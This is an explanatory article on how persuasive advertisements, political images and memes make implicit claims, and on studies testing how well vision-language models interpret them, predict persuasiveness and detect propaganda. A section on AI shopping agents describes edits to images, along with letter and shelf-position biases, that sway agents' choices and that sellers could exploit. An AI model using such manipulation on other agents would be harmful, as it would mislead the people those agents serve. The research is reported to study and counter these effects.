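# How AI systems read and make persuasive political and commercial images

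## How does a picture make a claim, and how is its effect measured?

People make persuasive images to change what others believe, feel, buy or vote for. These images include advertisements, campaign posters, television spots, propaganda and many internet memes. They rarely state their point. When a car advertisement shows a good-looking couple on an empty coast road, the viewer draws a conclusion about the car that isn't written anywhere on the page. That conclusion is the image's implicit claim. Two kinds of AI system now work with such images: vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, and image generators, which make or edit images from written instructions or other images. Judging either kind requires some understanding of how an image conveys an implicit claim and what would count as evidence that the claim persuaded viewers.

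### Pictures have no "because"

A picture cannot state that one thing causes another, or deny that something is so, as a sentence can. Sol Worth, an early theorist of visual media, made this point in the title of an article, "Pictures Can't Say Ain't". Messaris, in *What's Visual about "Visual Rhetoric"?*, summarises the distinction behind it: language has a syntax for making claims about reality, whereas images only present things. Kjeldsen (2010), in *Visual Tropes And Figures As Visual Argumentation*, adds that pictures lack words such as "because" and "therefore", which mark which part of an argument supports which. In an example from LibreTexts' online textbook page *Syntactic Indeterminacy*, a photograph of smiling people at an amusement park leads most viewers to connect the smiles with the park, but it is the viewers who infer that the park made people happy.

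Messaris considers it a strength that pictures leave part of a claim unstated. His book *Visual Persuasion*, which LibreTexts draws on, gives two reasons. The first is that viewers have to put in some effort to complete the thought, so the interpretation is partly their own, and people may be more easily persuaded by ideas they helped to build. The textbook introduces that last step with an "if", and it should probably remain conditional. The second reason is that an advertiser can imply something in a picture while "avoiding the consequences of saying it in words". Messaris's example is a 2008 anti-Obama video that set the candidate's image beside those of Paris Hilton and Britney Spears. In words, its makers claimed only that Obama was an even bigger star and was not ready to lead. Messaris thinks it hardly far-fetched that the pictures also hinted at a comparison with the two women's less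 flattering qualities, which the makers did not have to defend because they had not stated it.

A drawing has no standard way to mark its content as false, which can also hurt its maker. In July 2008 the *New Yorker* ran a cover that showed Barack Obama dressed as a Muslim and Michelle Obama as a sixties radical, with an American flag burning in the fireplace. The magazine meant to mock rumours about the couple, but critics complained that the cover needed a caption.

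In *Rhetoric of the Image*, an essay from the collection *Image-Music-Text*, the French critic Roland Barthes (1977) argued that every image carries a "floating chain" of possible meanings, from which the viewer picks some and ignores others. Text "anchors" the image by steering the viewer to the meaning the maker wants. An advertisement for d'Arcy preserves shows a few fruits scattered around a ladder, which the viewer might take as a sign of a poor harvest. The caption, "as if from your own garden", blocks that reading and suggests homegrown freshness instead.

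Barthes's main example was an advertisement for Panzani pasta, showing packets, a tin, tomatoes, onions and peppers spilling from a half-open string bag. He found at least four messages in the picture besides the words. The open bag suggests a trip to the market, and so freshness and home cooking. The tomato, the pepper and the poster's colours suggest Italy. Grouping the tin with the vegetables suggests that Panzani supplies everything for the meal, or that its tinned concentrate is as good as fresh produce. The arrangement also recalls a still-life painting. Barthes noted that the Italian message depends on French knowledge of tourist stereotypes, and that an Italian would barely notice it. An implicit claim therefore depends on both the picture and what its audience already knows. Barthes read political images the same way. A *Paris-Match* cover showed a young Black soldier in French uniform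 saluting, which he took to imply that France is a great empire that all its subjects serve gladly. Because the photograph presents this as plain fact, it gives the viewer no argument to dispute.

*The Rhetoric of Visual Arguments*, by Blair, holds that a picture can contain an argument. Some philosophers disagree because an argument needs statements that are true or false, and a picture is neither. Blair's counterexample is a cartoon that David Low drew before the Second World War. An Englishman reads his newspaper in a lawn chair beneath a heap of boulders. The lowest boulder, which holds up the rest, is labeled "Czecho", and someone out of sight has tied a rope to it. In the caption, the man asks what Czechoslovakia is to him. Low's point, that if Czechoslovakia falls, British security will fall after it, is easy to put into words and is either true or false. Blair concludes that an image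 contains an argument if one can state, consistently with the image, a reason for believing or doing something. Many commercials fail this test. Blair describes a Coca-Cola commercial in which an awkward boy wins over a figure skater with a Coke, and he finds that the story gives no such reason.

The test seems useful here, since writing out the unstated reason is more or less what researchers ask vision-language models to do. Blair also concedes a limit relevant to propaganda, which is that a visual argument usually has one or two premises and no room to raise and answer an objection.

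### The "Daisy" advertisement

The standard example is a television ad from the 1964 American presidential election, in which President Lyndon Johnson faced the Republican senator Barry Goldwater. Johnson's side paid to air it once, on NBC on September 7. Its official title is "Peace, Little Girl", according to the Library of Congress' *Daisy* (2016).

*Peace Little Girl (Daisy)* states very little explicitly. In the Museum of the Moving Image's transcript, a small girl in a field pulls petals off a flower and counts them, muddling the numbers. When she reaches nine, a man's voice begins a countdown from ten, and at zero a nuclear bomb explodes. Johnson's voice then contrasts a world in which all of God's children can live with "the darkness", and adds, "We must either love each other, or we must die."

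The spot never shows or mentions Goldwater. Blair classes it as a visual enthymeme. "Enthymeme" is Aristotle's term for an argument that leaves out a necessary premise for the audience to supply. As Blair reconstructs it, the argument is that Goldwater might start a nuclear war on a whim, that such a war would bring unspeakable horror on everyone, including innocent children, and that electing him would therefore endanger the nation. Blair grants that other wordings would work equally well, but says none has the force of the child followed by the mushroom cloud.

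Viewers supplied the premise about Goldwater's character. The historian Robert Mann explains in Smithsonian magazine's *How the “Daisy” Ad Changed Everything About Political Advertising* that they needed no reminding. Goldwater had joked about lobbing a missile into the men's room of the Kremlin and had called the nuclear bomb "merely another weapon", so the advertising agency, Doyle Dane Bernbach, could leave his name out of the ad.

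Only the request to the viewer is in plain words. It asks for a vote for Johnson on November 3 because "the stakes are too high for you to stay home," and it doesn't mention Goldwater either. His party had to put the accusation into words to object to it, and the Republican National Committee announced that the spot "implies that Senator Goldwater is a reckless man." The implication was intentional. Six days after the broadcast, Johnson's aide Bill Moyers wrote to the president that the idea was not to let Goldwater "get away with building a moderate image," the Museum of the Moving Image reports.

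Viewers who lack the shared knowledge can miss the claim. One reader commented on the Library of Congress's page about the ad that they could not tell whether it was for or against war.

### Metaphors and memes

Product advertisers have an advantage over political campaigns. Viewers already know that the ad's conclusion, which Kjeldsen calls the "final claim," is that they should buy the product, so they only have to work backwards to a reason. In an Energizer battery ad he discusses, a boy holding a brush full of red paint smiles down at a white dog, beside the slogan "Never let their toys die." A parent infers that the boy is about to paint the dog, and from there that longer-lasting batteries keep toys running and children out of trouble.

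The reason is often a visual metaphor, an image that describes one thing by merging it with another or placing it beside another. Kjeldsen analyses a campaign that advertised Kitadol, a Chilean medicine for menstrual pain, to women's male partners. A man with a newspaper glances nervously at a boxer, who sits where the man's wife would normally sit and glares into a pushchair. The slogan is "Get Her Back." The viewer sees that the boxer does not belong there, mentally replaces him with the wife, and infers a claim that few companies would put in writing, that women are like aggressive boxers during their periods and that Kitadol cures this.

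Researchers distinguish three ways of building a visual metaphor. The designer can place the two things side by side, fuse them into one object, or replace one with the other. *Refining replacements*, an experimental study, illustrates these with the idea that toothpaste is diamond. In the replacement version, a diamond lies on a toothbrush where the paste should be, and the Kitadol boxer is also a replacement. McQuarrie and Phillips (2005), in *Indirect Persuasion in Advertising*, propose that a metaphorical claim leaves consumers open to several favourable conclusions about a brand at once, where a literal claim might yield one.

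A meme combines a picture that people already know with new text. *Uncovering the linguistic rules at play in internet memes* (Vandelanotte and Dancygier, 2025) discusses one that puts the line "When you're on your lunch break and consider not going back" above Degas's painting of a listless woman in a café. The line has no main clause, and the painting takes its place, so the meme means that you feel like the woman when this happens. In another meme, the word "Monday" covers Will Smith as he slaps Chris Rock, who is labelled "me trying to enjoy the weekend". The meme is not a comment on Smith. *MemeCap* (Hwang and Shwartz, 2023) looked closely at 28 memes and found that 44% carried a metaphor that readers could understand only by combining image and text. A political meme can use the same construction to criticise a politician without any critical words, because the familiar picture already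 conveys contempt.

### Persuading and deceiving

Psychologists often use the Elaboration Likelihood Model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, to explain how much of this reasoning viewers carry out. In the model, a message can change an attitude by a central route, in which a person thinks about the content and weighs the reasons, or by a peripheral route, in which the person relies on quick cues such as an attractive face, a warm colour or a white coat. Which route dominates depends on how deeply the person processes the message. The marketing scholar Christine Moorman and her co-authors applied this to advertising, concluding that striking and emotional elements may help when consumers are unlikely to think hard, and that strong arguments work better when they do.

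Park and Kim (2025) point out in *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?* that the same visual element can work through either route. A viewer of "Daisy" may have considered who should control nuclear weapons, or may only have felt dread and associated it with a candidate.

The peripheral route raises the question of where persuasion ends. Blair holds that a person is persuaded only if he assents and could have refused. That standard counts threatening someone with a gun as persuasion, but not surgically rewiring his brain. Images of babies and puppies fall in between, because they trigger involuntary reactions that viewers have to resist deliberately. Most advertising still meets the standard, if only because people can and do ignore it.

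Deception is different from persuasion. It is usually defined as deliberately leading people to believe something that one knows or thinks is false. Low's cartoon could persuade people without deceiving them. A faked photograph of a candidate may completely fool a voter but not change her vote.

An image can be false in what it shows or in what it implies. A campaign advertisement shows something false when it uses a deepfake (a realistic AI-made image, video or recording of a real person doing or saying something that did not happen). Nobody believed that the girl in "Daisy" had died in an explosion, but Blair still calls the spot an indefensible slur on Goldwater. If he is right, the fault was in the premise that viewers supplied. This difference matters for policy because a notice that AI made an image corrects a false belief about where the image came from, but not a false claim that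 it implies. A rule against false implications would cover more, but someone would have to decide what a picture implies, and its maker can always deny having implied it.

### How the models work

A typical vision-language model divides an image into small squares. An image encoder, a neural network trained on a very large number of pictures, converts the squares into lists of numbers, and a connecting layer translates these into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image and the user's question together and produces an answer one word or word-fragment at a time, computing which continuation is likely at each step. Hwang and Shwartz describe two systems from 2023 that joined ready-made parts. MiniGPT4 linked an existing vision model to an existing language model with a single layer, while OpenFlamingo, an open version of the earlier model Flamingo,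 used a more elaborate connection. Developers now often train the parts together. Most captions in the datasets that Hwang and Shwartz surveyed describe what an image depicts, so a model is trained far more on naming a boxer than on working out an implicit claim, such as that the boxer stands for somebody's wife.

Many image generators work by diffusion. In training, developers add random noise to millions of captioned pictures, and a network learns to estimate the noise so that the system can subtract it. To make a new picture, the system converts the prompt into numbers, starts from pure noise, and removes it gradually over many steps, using the prompt to steer each step towards an image that fits the words. To make an edit, it starts from an existing picture instead. Other generators build an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. Hwang and Shwartz cite an experiment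 in which earlier generators did poorly on figurative prompts such as "My bedroom is a pigsty" but improved once a language model had added literal details like "messy bedroom".

### Scoring a reading, scoring an effect

To test how well a model reads images, researchers first have people label them and then count where the model agrees. Suppose human judges call 40 of 100 images persuasive and 60 not, and a model produces these answers:

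| | Judges: persuasive | Judges: not persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Model: persuasive | 38 (true positives) | 32 (false positives) |
| Model: not persuasive | 2 (false negatives) | 28 (true negatives) |

Precision is the share of the model's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of the real positives that it finds. F1 combines them and is low if either is low.

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 38/70 = 0.54

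recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 38/40 = 0.95

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.69

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all classes. For the class "not persuasive", precision is 28/30 and recall is 28/60, which gives an F1 of 0.62. Averaging this with the 0.69 for "persuasive" gives a macro-F1 of about 0.66. This average penalizes a model that ignores a class. A model that called all 100 images persuasive would have perfect recall and an F1 of 0.57 on that class, but an F1 of zero on the other, so its macro-F1 would be only 0.29. When there are many classes, as with the technique labels in propaganda datasets, a rare label counts as much as a common one.

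The lopsided pattern in the table is realistic. Park and Kim tested models on 562 image-message pairs that four human raters had agreed were clearly persuasive or clearly not. The models had near-perfect recall but produced many false positives.

Such scores measure agreement with human judges. They do not show that an image changed anyone's mind, and neither does the result of an election. Johnson won easily in 1964, but Mann notes that Goldwater's chances were already slim when "Daisy" ran, and television news replayed the spot in full, so no comparable group of unexposed voters remained. To get such a group on purpose, researchers assign people at random to see a message or not to see it, and then ask everyone the same question. Chance makes the groups alike on average in everything else. The persuasion effect is the difference between them:

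persuasion effect = share supporting the candidate among those shown the message − share among those not shown it

If 46.0% of the people who saw an advertisement support the candidate, compared with 45.2% of those who did not see it, the effect is 0.8 percentage points. The same difference is a relative increase of 1.8 percent, which sounds larger. The political scientist Alexander Coppock, interviewed for Rahmanan (2026), *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever*, puts the average immediate effect of a single political advertisement on vote choice at 0.7 or 0.8 points. He also found no correlation between the emotions an advertisement provokes and its success in changing minds, so asking viewers whether it moved them is a poor substitute for an experiment that compares people who saw it with people who did not.

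Effects this small are hard to detect. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone typically makes the two shares differ by about 2.2 points, nearly three times the 0.8-point effect. Reducing that noise to 0.4 points, half the size of the effect, would take roughly 31,000 people per group. A small experiment that finds no effect therefore doesn't rule out one of ordinary size.

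## Can AI models tell what an advertisement claims and whether it will persuade?

Experiments with 30,000 people per group are expensive. An advertiser or a regulator would save a lot of money if a vision-language model could identify what an image claims and predict whether it will persuade anyone. These tasks are different, because a viewer can understand that a poster promotes squats without being persuaded to do them. So far, models seem to be much better at identifying claims than at predicting persuasion.

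### Stating the claim

Identifying what an advertisement claims became a research task with Hussain, Thomas and colleagues' *Automatic Understanding of Image and Video Advertisements* (2017). They gathered 64,832 image advertisements by searching Google for brands, products and causes, and paid online workers to describe each one's message in the form "I should [Action] because [Reason]." One worker's answer was to buy Nike sportswear because it would give the wearer the determination of a star athlete. This format comes close to Blair's test for a visual argument, except that the workers had to supply a reason even when the advertisement offered none.

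Hussain and his co-authors also sorted a sample of the advertisements by how they make their point. Fewer than half of the labels they assigned were "straightforward", meaning that a system with perfect object and text recognition could work out the message. Other advertisements rely on symbols, such as a gun for danger, or on an implied physical process, such as the arms of a clock crushing a bear to suggest that time is running out.

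The neural network they trained did badly at explaining why viewers should take the action an advertisement promotes. Its one-word answers matched the key word of at least one of three human answers 11.48% of the time, though some were marked wrong only because they were synonyms. When the network only had to choose among 30 typical reasons, it was right 48% of the time. It identified the advertisement's topic from 38 options 60% of the time.

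Later researchers made the task multiple choice, which solved the problem of synonyms but could make the right answer too easy to spot. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, reached 95.2% accuracy without any training on advertisements. Bavaresco, Testoni and Fernández (2024), in *Don't Buy it!*, doubted that it had learned to reason about them, because much other research had found weak reasoning in models of this type. CLIP probably scored well because the wrong answers were easy to rule out. If they come from other advertisements, they mention other products, so a model that recognises a beer bottle can pick the sentence about beer.

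Malakouti, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking VLMs' Reasoning About Persuasive Atypical Images*, tested this with advertisements that show objects in impossible forms. One gives a beer the texture of a feather to suggest that it is light. Another shows potato chips as flames. Models had to pick a correct interpretation of each advertisement from a list of options. The researchers had GPT-4 write new wrong options by altering correct ones. For the beer advertisement, these were that the viewer should avoid beer, or should drink it because it is heavy. On a set of 250 advertisements, CLIP's accuracy fell from 97% with the old wrong options to 21% with the new ones. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, fell from 94% to 27%. The new version had 18 wrong options instead of 12, but that can explain only a little of the drop.

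Both models did well when a wrong option named the wrong object, but failed when it named the right object with the wrong action, reason or adjective. Such a system can recognize that a poster is about smoking but can't be relied on to tell whether it promotes or opposes smoking.

GPT-4V, the strongest vision model in the comparison, chose correctly 87% of the time. GPT-4 scored 97% without seeing the pictures, using descriptions that a vision-language model had written, partly in answer to the question "What is unusual about this image?" Malakouti and colleagues conclude that the vision models of the time reasoned less well than text-only ones. They may be right, but GPT-4 had also written the wrong options, which may have made them easy for it to reject.

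Older systems had similar trouble with metaphor. The image classifiers that Akula, Driscoll and colleagues (2022) trained in *MetaCLUE* distinguished visual metaphors from literal pictures more easily than from other symbolic pictures. Even GPT-4V often failed to name the two objects that an atypical advertisement combines, and its answers closely matched the human ones in 47% of cases.

Newer models have replaced all of these, and they have little difficulty with literal description. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to caption and categorise advertisements, and human reviewers found its output highly accurate on every dimension they assessed. Researchers have also built broader tests of what pictures imply, including II-Bench for English-language images and CII-Bench for Chinese ones. *MetaphorStar* (2026) describes both as requiring several steps of reasoning and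 some grasp of other people's minds. Given how well GPT-4V did, a 2026 model probably states the claim of an ordinary advertisement correctly most of the time. However, this extrapolates from a multiple-choice test, and writing out an implicit claim is harder than recognising it in a list.

### Ratings from 2,521 people

To test whether AI models can tell if an image will persuade, researchers need images that people have rated for persuasiveness. The main collection is the Personalized Visual Persuasion dataset, which Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) describe in *PVP*. It contains 28,454 images for 596 messages that each urge a behaviour, such as "Do not smoke".

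GPT-4o wrote the messages and then proposed reasons for following them, using nine strategies. Four are positive: others will think well of you, you will feel good, other people will feel good, or some other benefit will follow. Four are the negative versions of these, and the ninth is that everybody does it. For each reason, the researchers generated one picture with DALL-E and found another through Google, discarding pictures that contained too much text or did not convey the reason. Korean adults then rated, from 0 to 10, how strongly each image motivated them to adopt the behaviour. Each person saw images for only one message, and four people rated each image.

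Ratings varied widely with the message. Images for "Reduce your speed when there are many pedestrians" averaged 8.19, while those for "Do squats" averaged 1.70. People who already followed the advice gave an average rating of 5.0, compared with 4.3 from the rest, so the ratings partly measure what viewers think of the advice.

Kim, Han and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict individual viewers' ratings from the image, the message and a profile of each viewer. Its predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, reached 0.25 after training on the dataset. It reached 0.23 without information about the viewer's personality or values, so that information added very little in this test.

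### Relevant objects and false positives

Some of this failure must come from disagreement among viewers, since no prediction can match all their ratings. Park and Kim removed most of this disagreement by keeping only the images that all four raters had scored low (0 to 2) or all four had scored high (8 to 10). That left 562 image-message pairs, 384 low and 178 high. They then asked four models whether each image was persuasive for its message.

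| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Low images called persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 51.0% | 98.9% | 67.3% | 44% |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.1% | 44.1% | 97.2% | 60.7% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 63.9% | 46.3% | 88.8% | 60.9% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 55.0% | 40.5% | 89.9% | 55.9% | 61% |

The last column can be calculated from the others. GPT-5 missed only two of the 178 persuasive images, but it also labeled as persuasive 169 of the 384 images that none of the four raters found persuasive. A program that always answered "no" would be 68.3% accurate, and only GPT-5 beats that, by little more than a percentage point. But such a program would never find a persuasive image, so accuracy alone somewhat understates the models' performance.

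To find out what the models were responding to, Park and Kim measured colour, brightness, layout and content in every image. For the measurable features they computed a group difference:

Δ(f) = average of f among images judged persuasive − average of f among images judged unpersuasive

The researchers compared each feature's average in the images judged persuasive with its average in the rest, first using the human verdicts and then each model's. If a model weighed a feature as people do, the two differences would be about equal. The dominant colour was among three that suit the message in 53.4% of the images that people found persuasive and 38.3% of the rest, a difference of 15.1 points. Sorting the same images by GPT-5's verdicts gives a difference of 12.3 points, which is fairly close. On other features, the models differed more from people. For example, the share of a viewer's predicted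 attention that falls near the centre of the picture differed by 2.7 points between the human groups and by 7.0 points between Gemma 3's.

For content, they recorded whether the image showed an object named in the message, a person, or readable text. They report these results as odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means the odds of a "persuasive" verdict are twice as high when the feature is present, and a ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference. Asterisks mark ratios that chance is unlikely to explain.

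| Who judged | Relevant object | Person | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.36* | 1.25 | 0.60* |
| GPT-5 | 2.87* | 1.56* | 0.94 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.68* | 1.58* | 1.35 |
| Gemma 3 | 2.03* | 1.88* | 1.37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2.73* | 2.48* | 1.47 |

People and models both rate images higher when they show the relevant object. Only the models clearly rate images higher when they include people. People rate images with text lower, but none of the models clearly does the same.

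Park and Kim then looked only at the 384 unpersuasive images and compared those a model wrongly called persuasive with those it judged correctly. A relevant object in the image roughly doubled the odds of this error for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL. For Gemma 3, it multiplied the odds by 1.41, but that increase could be due to chance. They mainly conclude that models treat the presence of a relevant object as sufficient proof that an image persuades.

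The odds ratios alone do not establish this, because a sensible judge who treated the object as one clue among several would also make most of his false positives on images that contain it. The models' explanations are better evidence. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same dataset, describes an image for the message "Make coffee at home". A model called it persuasive because it showed a well-equipped kitchen with a coffee machine, but the raters had not found it persuasive. According to Lee and colleagues, models often stop there and give too little weight to whatever counts against the image, such as distracting objects or a cue too weak to make anyone act. Models showed much the same weakness on the beer advertisements, where they accepted a false statement because it named the right object.

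### Prompts that helped and prompts that hurt

If the models overrate certain cues, telling them not to might help. Park and Kim tried several ways of doing this. The table shows the change in each model's F1, in percentage points.

| Instruction added to the prompt | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Gemma 3 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat people in the image as neutral by default | +2.0 | +1.4 | +3.8 | +0.7 |
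| Consider all nine visual factors as supporting evidence | −0.4 | +0.1 | −1.6 | +3.1 |
| This relevant object is in the image | −1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| Think step by step | −0.5 | +2.3 | −6.0 | +4.5 |
| Find the objects, compare them with the message, then judge | −3.0 | +2.3 | −10.5 | +2.8 |
| Think step by step, and this relevant object is in the image | −5.1 | −2.7 | −7.4 | +3.8 |

The warning about people worked best, cutting the share of unpersuasive images that the models accepted by an average of 9.4 percentage points. It was also the bluntest, and included the sentence "Do not assume that including people automatically increases persuasiveness". Park and Kim wrote eight similar instructions about other single factors, such as colour or the position of the relevant object, and most of these raised F1 in three of the four models. The exception was usually GPT-5, which improved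 with only three of the nine single-factor instructions, so the favourable averages come largely from the weaker models.

Naming the relevant object made every model worse, which is what we would expect if they already gave it too much weight. Asking for reasoning helped two models and hurt two. GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting in the baseline test. When Park and Kim raised the setting to medium for the prompt that told it to look for objects first, its F1 fell by three points, so the minimal setting may not explain its false positives in the baseline test.

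The researchers also tested how each part of a model's reasoning affected its accuracy. Each model wrote a short explanation of how each relevant object affected the image's persuasiveness, without knowing the human verdict. GPT-5 then marked which words identified the object, which connected it to the message, and which drew the conclusion. Human checkers confirmed 92% of the markings. The researchers deleted one or two of these parts, gave the model what remained and asked for a new verdict. Deleting only the conclusion tended to lower accuracy, while keeping only the conclusion raised it in all four models.

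Park and Kim infer that the models fail to connect what they see with the image's purpose. The result also fits a simpler interpretation, that an explanation which points out a relevant object and says how it supports the message mostly gives reasons to answer "yes", and a model already inclined to say "yes" does better without it. Under either interpretation, a plausible explanation from the model doesn't indicate that its verdict is right.

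### How much the test can bear

Dropping the middling images probably made the task easier. When Park and Kim included less clear-cut images, bringing the total to 4,531, GPT-5's precision fell from 51% to 46% and its recall from 99% to 94%.

The people who rated the images hardly agreed with one another. Park and Kim report a chance-corrected agreement of 0.06 for the whole dataset, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their 562 pairs are about 2% of the images, and with agreement that low, some of the unanimous verdicts are probably coincidences. When a new group of online workers judged the same pairs in a rather different survey, their verdicts matched the original ones only 78% of the time. If that is roughly what a person can achieve, GPT-5's 70% is not as bad as it looks.

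The comparison is also hard to interpret because the raters' scores depend partly on the message. They rated how strongly an image motivated them, so someone who hates squats will give a low score to even an excellent picture promoting them. The models had to predict how persuasive people would find the image, and some of their "false positives" may be competent pictures promoting unwelcome advice. These would still be errors for anyone who wants to forecast an image's effect, but they would have more to do with predicting what people want than with reading images.

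Nobody checked whether the raters changed their behaviour, for example by driving more slowly or doing squats, and Kim, Han and colleagues concede that self-reported ratings may not fully capture such changes. Coppock found that the emotions a political advertisement provokes do not predict its success, which gives some reason for caution about relying on these ratings. The dataset also contains no candidates, and its messages promote habits rather than brands. A model could therefore match these raters perfectly and still be useless for choosing a campaign's advertisements.

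The bias looks consistent across models. Park and Kim found it in three sizes of Gemma 3, in InternVL3, and in two versions of Qwen3-VL. The Qwen3-VL version built for longer reasoning had higher recall than the ordinary one (97% against 87%) but lower precision (45% against 50%). Lee and colleagues found the same bias in four small open models, which had recall of 81% to nearly 100% and precision of 50% to 61% on a balanced test set. Three of the four did worse when asked to give an explanation before answering.

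Lee and colleagues also improved small models' verdicts by training each model on about 820 images labelled with human verdicts. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on persuasive and unpersuasive images, rose from 51–65% to 72–75%. So few examples are unlikely to have taught the models much about persuasion in general. More likely, they corrected the models' tendency to call images persuasive too readily. Training on written explanations as well gave similar accuracy, and models with better verdicts did not necessarily explain more faithfully what had driven those verdicts.

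These two groups tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest 2026 models may perform differently. Until someone tests them, anyone who uses a model to choose among generated images should first compare its assessments with those of real viewers.

### When the viewer is a model

AI models are increasingly part of the audience too, because people have begun to let AI agents compare products, hotels and houses for them. Product photographs can influence an agent that looks at them. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, Pranav M R and colleagues, 2026) measured this influence with photographs of products, houses, hotels and synthetic job candidates, 100 of each.

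They first had an image generator make each picture more appealing while keeping the product, building or person the same. It could change the background, the lighting, the framing or the props. Then they refined the edits in rounds. Gemini 3 Flash compared two versions of a picture, in both orders, and the researchers threw out any verdict that changed with the order. A language model used the feedback to write new editing instructions for the losing version, and the contest went on until neither version had a clear advantage. The method assumes that a model acts as if each picture had a value U:

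probability of choosing a over b = σ(U(a) − U(b))

Here σ is a function that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1, so two pictures of equal value each win half the time. If an edit makes a picture win more often, it has raised the picture's value to the model, even though the item for sale has not changed.

Nine leading vision-language models then chose between images. The edits shifted their choices significantly, and the refined edits shifted them further than the first round had. Edited images also shifted human choices in an online experiment with 154 people. Human shoppers therefore share at least part of the models' weakness, and some of the edits may simply be good product photography. The job candidates are a more troubling case, because a better-lit portrait isn't evidence of who should get the job. The models saw only pictures and a short instruction, whereas in a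 real shop, prices and reviews would compete with the photograph.

*Seeing Like a Shopper* (Kim, Baek and Lee, 2026) tested newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, by having them imitate real households and buy groceries from pictures of shelves. Two of the three authors work for a company, Intellicia. A "SPECIAL" sign on a product multiplied its purchases by 1.40, which is close to the measured effect of in-store displays at two American retailers (1.37 to 1.54). Because the models were told to imitate particular households, this result shows how well they simulate people. It is weaker evidence about how an agent would shop on a user's behalf.

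The same study found that factors unrelated to the product affected the models' choices. When letters marked the products on a shelf, the models favoured the letter A, in the worst case raising its odds 8.8 times. They also had a preference for the top of the image that was several times stronger than people's. In one test the researchers painted the labelled products grey to leave nothing to choose between, and Qwen3.8-Flash still picked A 45.3% of the time, compared with the 9.0% expected from an even choice. A seller could profit from this by getting the first slot, without improving the product or its picture.

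Both groups tried to counter the influences they had found. Kim, Baek and Lee estimated the effects of letters and positions separately and subtracted them, which reduced how often Qwen3.8-Flash chose A to 13.9%. Cherep and colleagues made the competing pictures more alike in background and other context before the model chose. This reduced the effect of the edits but did not remove it.

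## Can AI models decode memes and propaganda?

Memes often depend even more than advertisements on what viewers already know, including that week's news. Social media companies still want software that separates propaganda and hate from jokes, because people post far more memes than moderators can review. With training, models have become fairly good at this on the best-known test, but on memes from real political feeds, they miss much of the propaganda and flag many harmless jokes.

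### A harmless picture and a harmless caption

Douwe Kiela and colleagues at Facebook AI released that test, Hateful Memes, in 2020. It contains about 10,000 memes and is meant to stop a model from succeeding on the caption alone. The researchers illustrated the idea with insults instead of hate speech. A caption telling someone that they smell lovely today is kind over a picture of roses but rude over a picture of a skunk. The skunk picture is also harmless with a plain remark about skunks. For many of the hateful memes, the researchers made harmless versions by changing only the picture or only the caption. The same words and pictures therefore appear in both hateful and harmless memes, and a model has to combine them to tell which memes are hateful.

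The design seems to work. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) trained some classifiers on the pictures alone and others on the captions alone. Of the 2,000 test memes, 1,250 are not hateful, so always answering "not hateful" would be right 62.5% of the time. The image-only classifiers averaged 61.5% and the text-only ones 63.8%, so they had learned almost nothing from the picture or the caption alone.

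The same researchers then trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on whole memes. They tested the trained model on Hateful Memes and on ArMeme, a collection of Arabic memes from social media with four labels: propaganda, not propaganda, not a meme, and other.

The model first learned to imitate examples, each with a label, an explanation and a chain of reasoning that GPT-4.1 had written. Reinforcement learning followed. The model wrote 16 answers for every meme, a formula gave each answer a reward, and training made the better ones more likely according to their advantage:

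advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

The right label and the right format each made up 35% of the reward. The remaining 30% depended on how closely the explanation matched a reference and on the lengths of the explanation and the reasoning. Rewarding longer reasoning was necessary because the model's rewards had kept rising while its reasoning shrank, sometimes to nothing.

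The table shows the macro-F1 at each stage.

| System | Hateful Memes | ArMeme |
|---|---|---|
| Best image-only classifier | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted (better of two prompts) | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, prompted to reason | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| The same model after imitating examples | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 0.60 |
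| After more training on its own majority answers | 0.79 | 0.61 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating labelled examples, and reinforcement learning added 0.02 on one dataset and 0.06 on the other. For the last step, the researchers picked 2,000 unlabelled memes on which the model had given inconsistent answers, and treated its most common answer to each as correct. The gain on ArMeme was barely significant. On Hateful Memes, the model caught 64.4% of hateful memes, down from 72.9%. If a model leans towards "not hateful", that will usually be its most common answer, so training on that answer can strengthen the error.

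The final model scored 0.61 on ArMeme but found only 41.8% of the propaganda, missing about 160 of the 275 propaganda memes in the test. A classifier can tell a lot from the words in ordinary memes, and ArMeme has no harmless near-copies deliberately added to it. This is probably why the text-only classifier comes much closer to the full model on ArMeme than on Hateful Memes.

Prompting alone was much less reliable. Llama 3.2 labeled about 95% of the ArMeme test items as not memes and was right 7% of the time. Asking the nine models for step-by-step reasoning raised their average macro-F1 by 0.022 on Hateful Memes and 0.079 on ArMeme.

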